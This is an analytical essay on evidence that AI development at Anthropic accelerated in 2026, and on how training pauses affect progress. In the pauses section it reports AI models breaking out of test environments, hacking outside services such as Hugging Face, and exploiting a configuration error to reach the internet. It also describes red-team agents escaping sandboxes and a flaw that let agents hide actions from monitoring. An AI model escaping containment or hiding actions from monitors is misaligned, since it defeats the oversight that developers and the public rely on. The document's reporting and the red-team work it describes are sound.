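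In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi says that Anthropic's earlier models had scored well below OpenAI's and that Mythos moved the company narrowly ahead on Naam's conversion. Mythos was therefore about four months early compared with Anthropic's earlier models, but roughly on time compared with the industry. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, used the industry comparison to argue against alarm, while thezvi preferred to compare Mythos with earlier Claude models. Mythos presumably shared whatever weakness on these tests had held those models back, so its higher score is a break in the trend.

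The industry comparison is the right one for forecasting when anyone will reach a given ability. The comparison with earlier Claude models is better for finding out whether Anthropic's research has sped up, but it can't distinguish a developer that has become faster from one that is catching up after falling behind.

Converting the scores into time horizons made the improvement look larger. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated that the horizon at 50% success had doubled almost three times since Opus 4.6, from about 12 hours to 87. Todd's conversion gave about 40 hours instead. METR couldn't check either figure, because its longest task took people 30 hours.

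The horizon at 80% success is shorter, so it is easier to test. Todd had flagged this measure as one to watch and expected about six hours for Mythos. On METR's chart, as Naam describes it, Mythos reached four hours, up from about one hour for Opus 4.6. That is less than Todd expected, but it is still two doublings in two months, at a time when one doubling took about four months. Some of this gain may be catching up to the trend, since Opus 4.6 was on or slightly below it at 80%.

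Of Todd's explanations, an unusually large training run has the most specific support. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests the model is about five times as large. Ho and colleagues estimate that a fivefold increase in training compute adds roughly half a year of progress, about what Mythos delivered. But price is indirect evidence of size, because a company can also charge more for a much stronger product.

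Another of Todd's readers doubted his suggestion that models might be acquiring general skills for long tasks, arguing that junior programmers who can finish a task lasting several weeks are not necessarily ready to plan and guide a large project for years.

Anthropic rejected the idea that AI had caused the step. In the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, it called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The people responsible for those gains had told Anthropic in interviews that the models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive. The interviews also covered only past work. If Mythos itself made Anthropic's researchers faster, the effect would appear only in models released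 months later.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company plans to have stronger security and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development before it reaches that threshold, so its estimates of its own speed affect when it puts these measures in place.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

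In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR later calculated the factor from Anthropic's private numbers and got 1.97, just under two, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. But METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The August report also covered two unreleased models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5, and Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

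The system cards for two later models gave lower figures than 1.97. According to thezvi, the speed-up was at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 in the Claude Haiku 5.5 card.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR published its findings on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, four of its researchers had worked with Anthropic's data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, records of how much more efficient the training methods had become, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 staff. In return, Anthropic could remove any confidential information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

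The trend in Anthropic's AECI scores is the result outsiders can best examine. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR's comparison, which found about as much progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

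Based on all the evidence they have seen, most of METR's researchers now believe that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the interval for the AECI because it also covers doubts about what the index measures and how to interpret the other evidence. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of the full text, also mentions disagreement within the team.

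| Estimate | Anthropic's pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August figures | 1.97 |
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR's trend in the AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can tell whether the true figure is just above or just below Anthropic's threshold of two. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market launch that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

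METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Anthropic uses far more compute than it did a year ago, but its compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, so the old trend already includes that growth. Compute could explain a steeper trend only if it had started growing by a larger factor each year. METR checked the figures and found that it had not. Readers can't verify this because the detailed figures are confidential.

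This finding is compatible with an unusually large training run for Mythos. If a laboratory's compute normally grows fivefold a year, that growth can come a little each month or all at once in April. The total at the end of the year is the same either way, but the scores will jump in April if the growth comes all at once.

### How a jump can double the measured rate

Toby Ord made the most specific case for a jump. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, he argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, he puts Anthropic's progress at only about 1.4 times its earlier pace.

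A rough calculation shows how a fairly small jump can have such a large effect. Measure progress in years at the old rate, and suppose that a jump of *J* years occurs *s* years into a period of *T* years. If the models are spread evenly over the period, a straight line through their scores has the slope

measured rate = r + 6Js(T − s)/T³

where *r* is the true rate after the breakpoint, as a multiple of the old one. Mythos came about halfway through the year from October 2025 to October 2026, so *T* is 1 and *s* is 0.5, and the formula becomes r + 1.5J. Six months of progress in two is a jump of four months, or a third of a year, which adds 0.5 to the measured rate. Subtracting this from METR's 1.9 leaves 1.4, the same as Ord's figure.

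A single jump would have to be about seven months to explain the whole speed-up without any change in the rate. Seven months is more than Todd's estimate for Mythos, but not far above the jump of at least six months that *Over eight months of progress in two* implies. If the analyst forces the old and new lines to meet in October 2025, the jump would have to be about a third larger.

Ord's figure of 1.4 is just below METR's 95% interval for the AECI, but inside its wider range of 1.3 to 3. The interval alone can't rule out his reading, because it measures uncertainty about the slope of a line assuming that a line is the right shape, which Ord disputes.

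METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks, and with certain models left out. Almost every version still gave a rate about twice as fast. These checks help rule out a single outlier as the cause, but they are less useful for ruling out a lasting jump. If every model Anthropic built after Mythos inherited its advantage, those models would also be above the old trend line, and removing Mythos would hardly change the slope.

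The breakpoint in October 2025, six months before Mythos, doesn't prove that progress sped up well before the large training run either. A fitted line that can't jump starts bending before a step, as it did with the first reasoning models in 2024, so a single jump at Mythos could also produce an earlier breakpoint. TasteVal, the benchmark of research skill, provides better evidence for a change in late 2025. Its break fell that December on a model from OpenAI, so Mythos can't have caused it.

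### What the unreleased models add

Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos fairly well. METR's chart adds three unreleased models. One finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported 1.9 instead of the Haiku 5.5 card's earlier 1.7 because it included these models.

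Adding the three unreleased models raised the estimated rate of improvement, which counts against a pure jump. If the models had jumped once and then kept improving at the old rate, a line fitted through the jump would be too steep, and each new model would fall below it and lower the estimate. At least part of the speed-up since October 2025 therefore probably comes from a faster rate.

This is tentative because the three models may share one good base model, and because the chart may mix release dates with the dates training ended, which would make the end of the line too steep.

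More models will make the difference clearer. The formula gives the speed-up that an analyst would measure if models keep arriving evenly and nothing else changes:

| What happened after October 2025 | Measured in October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month jump, then the old rate | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Four-month jump and a rate of 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| No jump and a rate of 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

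If Mythos only brought later gains forward, progress would have to be slower than the old rate for a while, so the estimate would fall even faster than in the first row. The figures published so far show no sign of such a slowdown.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answered Ord differently, arguing that the AECI scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. METR has stated that the confidential evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but it gives people outside Anthropic no new reason to think that the models started improving faster rather than jumped once.

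### Catching up and a slow start

METR found a smaller speed-up when it compared Anthropic with other developers instead of with Anthropic's own past. METR's two explanations were that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did.

A developer can improve much faster than before by catching up with its rivals, even if the frontier has not sped up. Suppose a developer's old pace matched the frontier's. If it was four months behind a year ago and is one month ahead now, it has covered 17 months of the frontier's progress in 12, which is 1.4 times its old pace. To reach 1.9 times, it would have to gain almost 11 months on its rivals in a year, for example by going from ten months behind to nearly one month ahead.

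Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up to the frontier. The public ECI supports this view up to September 2026, when the frontier was still on Epoch AI's fitted trend. But catching up ends when a company takes the lead. From then on, its pace is the frontier's pace, so if Anthropic has really doubled its rate of improvement, the frontier must now speed up as well.

The first score that helps answer this question came in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Claude Fable 5 already held the public record in June with 162.5, so catching up with rivals can't explain Anthropic's gain since then. Over about five months, that gain is a rate of roughly 27 points a year, nearly twice the industry trend of 14. But if each score has an error of about 2 points, the standard error of this rate is about 7 points a year, and Epoch changed its statistics between the two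 scores. The result is consistent with a doubled rate but doesn't rule out a slower one.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli also tried to test METR's result with public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced, according to 80,000 Hours.

A slow start would also inflate the speed-up. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the company's normal pace was 25% faster than in those years, METR's speed-up factor falls from 1.9 to 1.5. A normal pace is hard to determine for a company that has existed for only a few years and has grown enormously in that time.

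### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI adds the other 0.8.

METR reached this figure partly by ruling out other explanations, including training compute, hiring, new data and a big research breakthrough. Any of these could have started the speed-up, but METR doubted that they could have kept it going for a year. AI use, however, kept growing. Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish. By August, it did about a quarter that way, under human supervision. One researcher credited AI with promising directions that staff found by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked.

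80,000 Hours also cites the timing as evidence of AI's role, because the speed-up seems to begin in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Even if that date were certain, it would be weak evidence, because METR believes other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff give higher estimates than anyone else. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

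Todd's figures give an idea of the difference. He reckoned in the spring that a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If the relation is a power law, these two numbers imply

overall speed-up = productivity gain^0.39

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
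| 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 2.6 |

The second row matches Anthropic's estimate that a fourfold productivity gain would less than double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate and treats a true fourfold gain as a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

If Anthropic moves at twice its old pace with AI and would move at 1.2 times that pace without it, AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. By this formula, researchers would have to be about 3.7 times as productive as without AI. Earlier estimates were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 shortly before Mythos. In July, METR (2026) used the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produced to argue that their gain was plausibly above 2. Its estimate was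 2.3 to 2.7 when it assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. METR warned that even this could be too high, because AI may write twice as many lines for the same result, and some of the code may be work that nobody would have bothered with before.

The estimates rise through the year, though they don't all measure the same thing. Either the gain kept rising steeply into October, or the formula understates what productive researchers can achieve, or AI's share of the speed-up is below 80%. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which.

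According to Naam, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, but they leave open how much came from AI. This need not contradict METR, which excluded only faster growth in training compute, one part of spending. The two explanations can also overlap. When Anthropic pays for more computing power to run AI agents in its research, an economist may count this as higher spending, while METR counts it as AI doing research.

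All the evidence so far comes from tasks that a computer or a clear set of rules can grade. Naam contrasts these tasks with real work inside AI companies, where models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons estimated from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. This gap is a reason to doubt that progress on messy work has sped up as much as progress on tests, although it reflects the level of ability and not Anthropic's rate of progress. METR notes the same limit, but adds that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in practical effects.

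### Redactions and reactions

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought AI's contribution was hard to quantify exactly. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

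Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace. Other critics questioned whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it depends on the company's cooperation, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. It also published a conclusion that Anthropic had reason to find awkward, and acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement more than they should have to.

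Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was lead author of its scenario *AI 2027*, had the strongest reaction. He now expects that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". In the scenario, AI research doesn't reach a speed-up like the one METR found until early 2027, which would put Anthropic a few months ahead of the scenario.

An intelligence explosion requires the rate of progress to keep rising, so a single doubling is not enough. 80,000 Hours describes a possible version in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. If the first step ran from October 2025 to October 2026, the second would bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate between October 2026 and April 2027, whereas a steady doubled rate would bring one. If the steps kept halving in length, the curve would go to infinity in October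 2027. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further and found no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

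## When AI progress seems to slow, is it lost or only delayed?

In November 2024, two years before METR reported on Anthropic's speed-up, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that AI progress was slowing, with larger training runs bringing smaller gains. They relied mostly on unnamed people inside the companies, who described models that nobody outside could test. OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, was reportedly a smaller step up from GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off.

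Later analyses found that progress sped up in the same year. Epoch AI's fitted trend steepens in April 2024, seven months before these reports. The two accounts are compatible because the reports were about the return on one input, pre-training, while the ECI measures the results of everything developers do. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137.6 on the ECI. The reasoning model o1 had come out ten weeks earlier and scored 142.7 in Epoch AI's data. Had the frontier followed the trend for non-reasoning models, it would not have reached o1's score until the spring of 2026.

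So the insiders were probably right about pre-training, but anyone who concluded that AI as a whole was slowing was wrong. Nobody could have determined this from the scores at the time, because reasoning models had been public for only two months, and the waiting times calculated earlier imply that a change of this size takes about 15 months to recognise.

If the price of Claude Mythos Preview reflects its size, larger training runs eventually resumed. One model is weak evidence, but the half-year of progress it brought is more consistent with large runs being delayed than with them no longer being useful.

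### What stops, and what keeps growing

A deliberate pause is simpler to analyse than a fading method, because it has a start and an end. Suppose every leading developer pauses for six months. Before the pause, the frontier was rising by 14 ECI points a year, half from compute and half from better methods and data. A training run takes three months, and developers normally release a model as soon as it is ready.

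If releases stop but training continues, the public frontier stops advancing and falls six months behind trend. When the pause ends, developers release their newest models and the public frontier returns to trend.

If training stops for six months, chips still arrive and researchers still have ideas. When training restarts, developers can use all the computing power they would have had by then. But research that needs large training runs also stops during the pause. If that research is half of the work on methods, developers lose half of six months' gains from methods, or 1.75 points, which leaves the frontier permanently six weeks behind where it would have been.

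If all inputs stop growing for six months, the models already in training still come out on time. Then nothing improves for six months, and everything afterwards arrives six months later than it would have, whatever the shape of the progress curve.

| Lead over trend, in months | Month 3 | Month 6, just before the restart | Month 9 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only releases stop | −3 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
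| Training stops, chips and ideas build up | −3 | −6 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| All inputs stop growing | 0 | −3 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A halt in releases and a halt in training look identical until the restart in month 6. In that month, the interruption that does the most lasting harm to progress looks the mildest, so the depth of a slowdown is very weak evidence of whether it will last.

The lasting part follows from a simple product:

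lasting delay = length of the pause × share of progress that stops building up

The share lost is zero when only releases stop and one when all inputs stop growing. In the training halt example, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The true share could be higher because researchers would also have to keep working with the old models, which matters if AI causes as much of Anthropic's speed-up as METR believes.

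Six months of progress on this trend is 7 points. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. A six-month delay would therefore leave the frontier's time horizon about 2.6 times shorter than it would otherwise be.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted parts of their training in 2026 after their models reached outside systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers. It then paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.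 Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the restart date and adds that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Meanwhile, OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release after finding that the model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

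In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days and resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that this time the company barred internet access.

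Anthropic's interruptions began earlier and attracted less attention. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April it froze changes to its RL environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and during the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily moved from pre-training or RL to safeguards. After the summer's incidents, it paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks.

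| Developer | What stopped | For how long | What had resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to RL environments | About a month from April | All changes, after a rebuilt review process |
| OpenAI | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Smaller-scale work first, under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | The largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The run itself, but not all smaller experiments |
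| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks in the summer | Most RL by 31 August |
| OpenAI | RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 days in September | Both, on 1 October |

These pauses mostly resemble the training halt in the example, though all were shorter and narrower. Nothing suggests that either company stopped taking delivery of chips, but research did suffer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems.

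The new safeguards also use computing power for as long as they run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. If this applied to every calculation in a training run, the same chips would do 1/1.2, or 83%, as much training. At fivefold growth a year, that loss equals about six weeks of compute growth, which corresponds to 0.8 ECI points or three weeks of progress. This is an upper limit, since monitoring doesn't cover everything. The delay would last as long as the monitoring does, but it would not grow. At three weeks, it would be nearly as long as OpenAI's two training pauses, which took 25 days together.

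### Did the next models catch up?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that the new model scored 5 points above GPT-6 Astra on its index, behind only Claude Fable 5.2. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi points out that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum effort setting, and that one setting lower the top models tie at 62.

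A gain of 5 points in eleven weeks rules out a long standstill, but not a lasting delay of a few weeks. Measuring such a delay would require the score of the model OpenAI would have released without the pauses.

The ECI is little help in telling whether there was a delay. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models top the index, so GPT-6.2 Astra has overtaken GPT-6 Astra there too. But it could rank in the top two with a month's delay or with none.

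Anthropic's scores show no lasting delay either. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164 in September, and Fable 5.2 reached 174 about two months later. Some of the difference may come from the new statistics behind the index, but other tests also show a large gain. On FrontierSWE, a programming benchmark, the score rose from 56.3% to 69.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Catching up after the summer's pause can't explain a 10-point rise in ECI, because four weeks of progress at 14 points a year is only about 1 point.

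By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's pauses are a weak test. Even if all progress had stopped for 25 days and OpenAI had never made up the loss, its models would be only 1 point below their old path, and each score typically has an error of 2 points or more. Under the rule of Weatherhead and colleagues, detecting a 1-point shift with 2-point errors would take about 44 later scores, or eleven years of quarterly records. By then Epoch AI would have re-estimated the old scores many times, since they can move slightly whenever new results enter the index.

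A single company's pause also has little effect on the frontier, because its rivals keep setting records. If two equally fast developers each release a model every four months, taking turns, the frontier is never more than two months old. If one of them stops for six months, the frontier is never more than four months old, so the pause sets it back by at most two months, and the loss disappears when that developer returns. The effect is smaller with three or more leading developers. In November, Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, before OpenAI released its new Astra.

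Comparing OpenAI with a developer that kept going might have worked better. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic insisted it didn't need to slow down, and suggested that the two companies might have different release timelines. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. That leaves no unaffected developer to serve as a comparison, in the way that cities with few old cars did for Mian and Sufi.

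Release dates would give the wrong impression, because OpenAI launched models during the 11-day training pause. It released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, according to its own release list.

Test scores may also recover before other qualities do. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did not stay within its instructions well enough. thezvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra very intelligent and good at pleasing an automatic grader, but poor at working out what its user wants. If he is right, OpenAI's delay in fixing the problem that helped hold back the earlier model is longer than benchmark scores suggest.

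### Does a pause store up faster progress?

Critics of pauses argue that halting training creates a compute overhang. Developers keep acquiring chips during the pause, so when training resumes, they can make in one step the gains they would otherwise have made gradually. The public then gets less time to adjust to each new level of ability, and the pause has achieved little.

In the six-month example, the first full-size run after the restart lifts the frontier by about 5 points. A longer pause produces a bigger jump. Suppose training stops for two years, and the computing power available for a single run grows 25-fold in the meantime. The extra compute adds 14 points, and research that doesn't need large runs adds another 7. The first new model is therefore 21 points better than the last one, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The frontier is then only six months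 behind where it would have been without the pause.

This argument assumes that companies keep buying chips during the pause. Developers pay for chips partly with revenue from new models, and investors may not fund data centres for models that nobody is allowed to train. If orders fell enough that available computing power grew only fivefold, the first new model would gain 14 points instead of 21, and the lasting delay would be a year instead of six months. How far orders fall depends on how long the pause lasts. Companies commit to buildings years ahead, so a halt of a few weeks would have almost no effect on orders, but one with no announced end could reduce them a great deal.

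Lower spending doesn't completely remove the overhang, because a company can save the money and buy better chips later. At the recent rate of improvement, a dollar buys about 22% more computing power after six months.

Developers can accumulate more and better chips during a slowdown, but they can't save unused computing time. A chip that stands idle in March can't do two months' work in April. In practice, few chips would stand idle, since developers would use them to serve customers or run smaller experiments, which can help later training through revenue or new ideas.

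A sudden 25-fold increase would also be hard to carry out. Methods that work in small runs can fail in large ones, and developers normally find this out by scaling up in stages, which they would not have done during a long halt. A cautious developer would probably run several intermediate sizes first, spreading the catch-up over a year or more, though a developer in a close race might skip those runs.

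The overhang from pauses as short as those of 2026 is too small to worry about, because two weeks of growth in computing power adds about a quarter of a point. The argument is more serious for a pause of one or two years with a known end date, during which companies would have good reason to keep building.

### What a delay is worth

A delay can be useful even if progress later returns to its old path. During its 11 days without frontier training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, and the repairs remain useful however quickly its scores recover. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI reported fixing all the vulnerabilities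 that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

The date when AI first reaches a particular level can matter more than where the frontier stands years later. Under the same six-month training halt, a dangerous ability due in month 3 would arrive in month 9, six months late, but one due in month 24 would arrive only six weeks late. A pause therefore delays a worrying ability most when it starts shortly before that ability is due, provided people can tell when that is.

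In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed slowing the leading developers to gain "an extra year or two". If this means a lasting delay, short training pauses won't provide it. With the share of 0.25 from the example, a one-year delay would require a four-year halt in training. Halving the growth of all inputs would produce the same delay in two years, but developers would have to limit chips and research as well as training runs.

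The most obvious objection is that developers who slow down may be overtaken by those who don't. Anthropic made a version of this argument in February 2026, when it withdrew a promise to pause training if its models became too capable to control, citing the danger of one developer pausing alone. In its August statement, Anthropic distinguishes decisions within one company from pacing across the field, which it thinks needs coordination between governments and industry that outsiders can verify. So Amodei's aim doesn't contradict the February decision, but it depends on an agreement that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can produce by itself.

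Another objection is that the extra time might achieve nothing. Safety research often needs the newest models, so a halt that kept researchers from using them would slow that work too. OpenAI reduced this problem in August by moving its safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. A longer slowdown would also postpone any benefits later models could bring, for example in medicine. That delay is certain, while the value of the extra time depends on how well people use it.

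I give more weight to the first of these objections than to the overhang. An agreement to slow down could also limit the burst of catch-up afterward, by letting training runs grow only in stages. Without an agreement, pauses have so far lasted days or weeks, and the frontier has kept rising.
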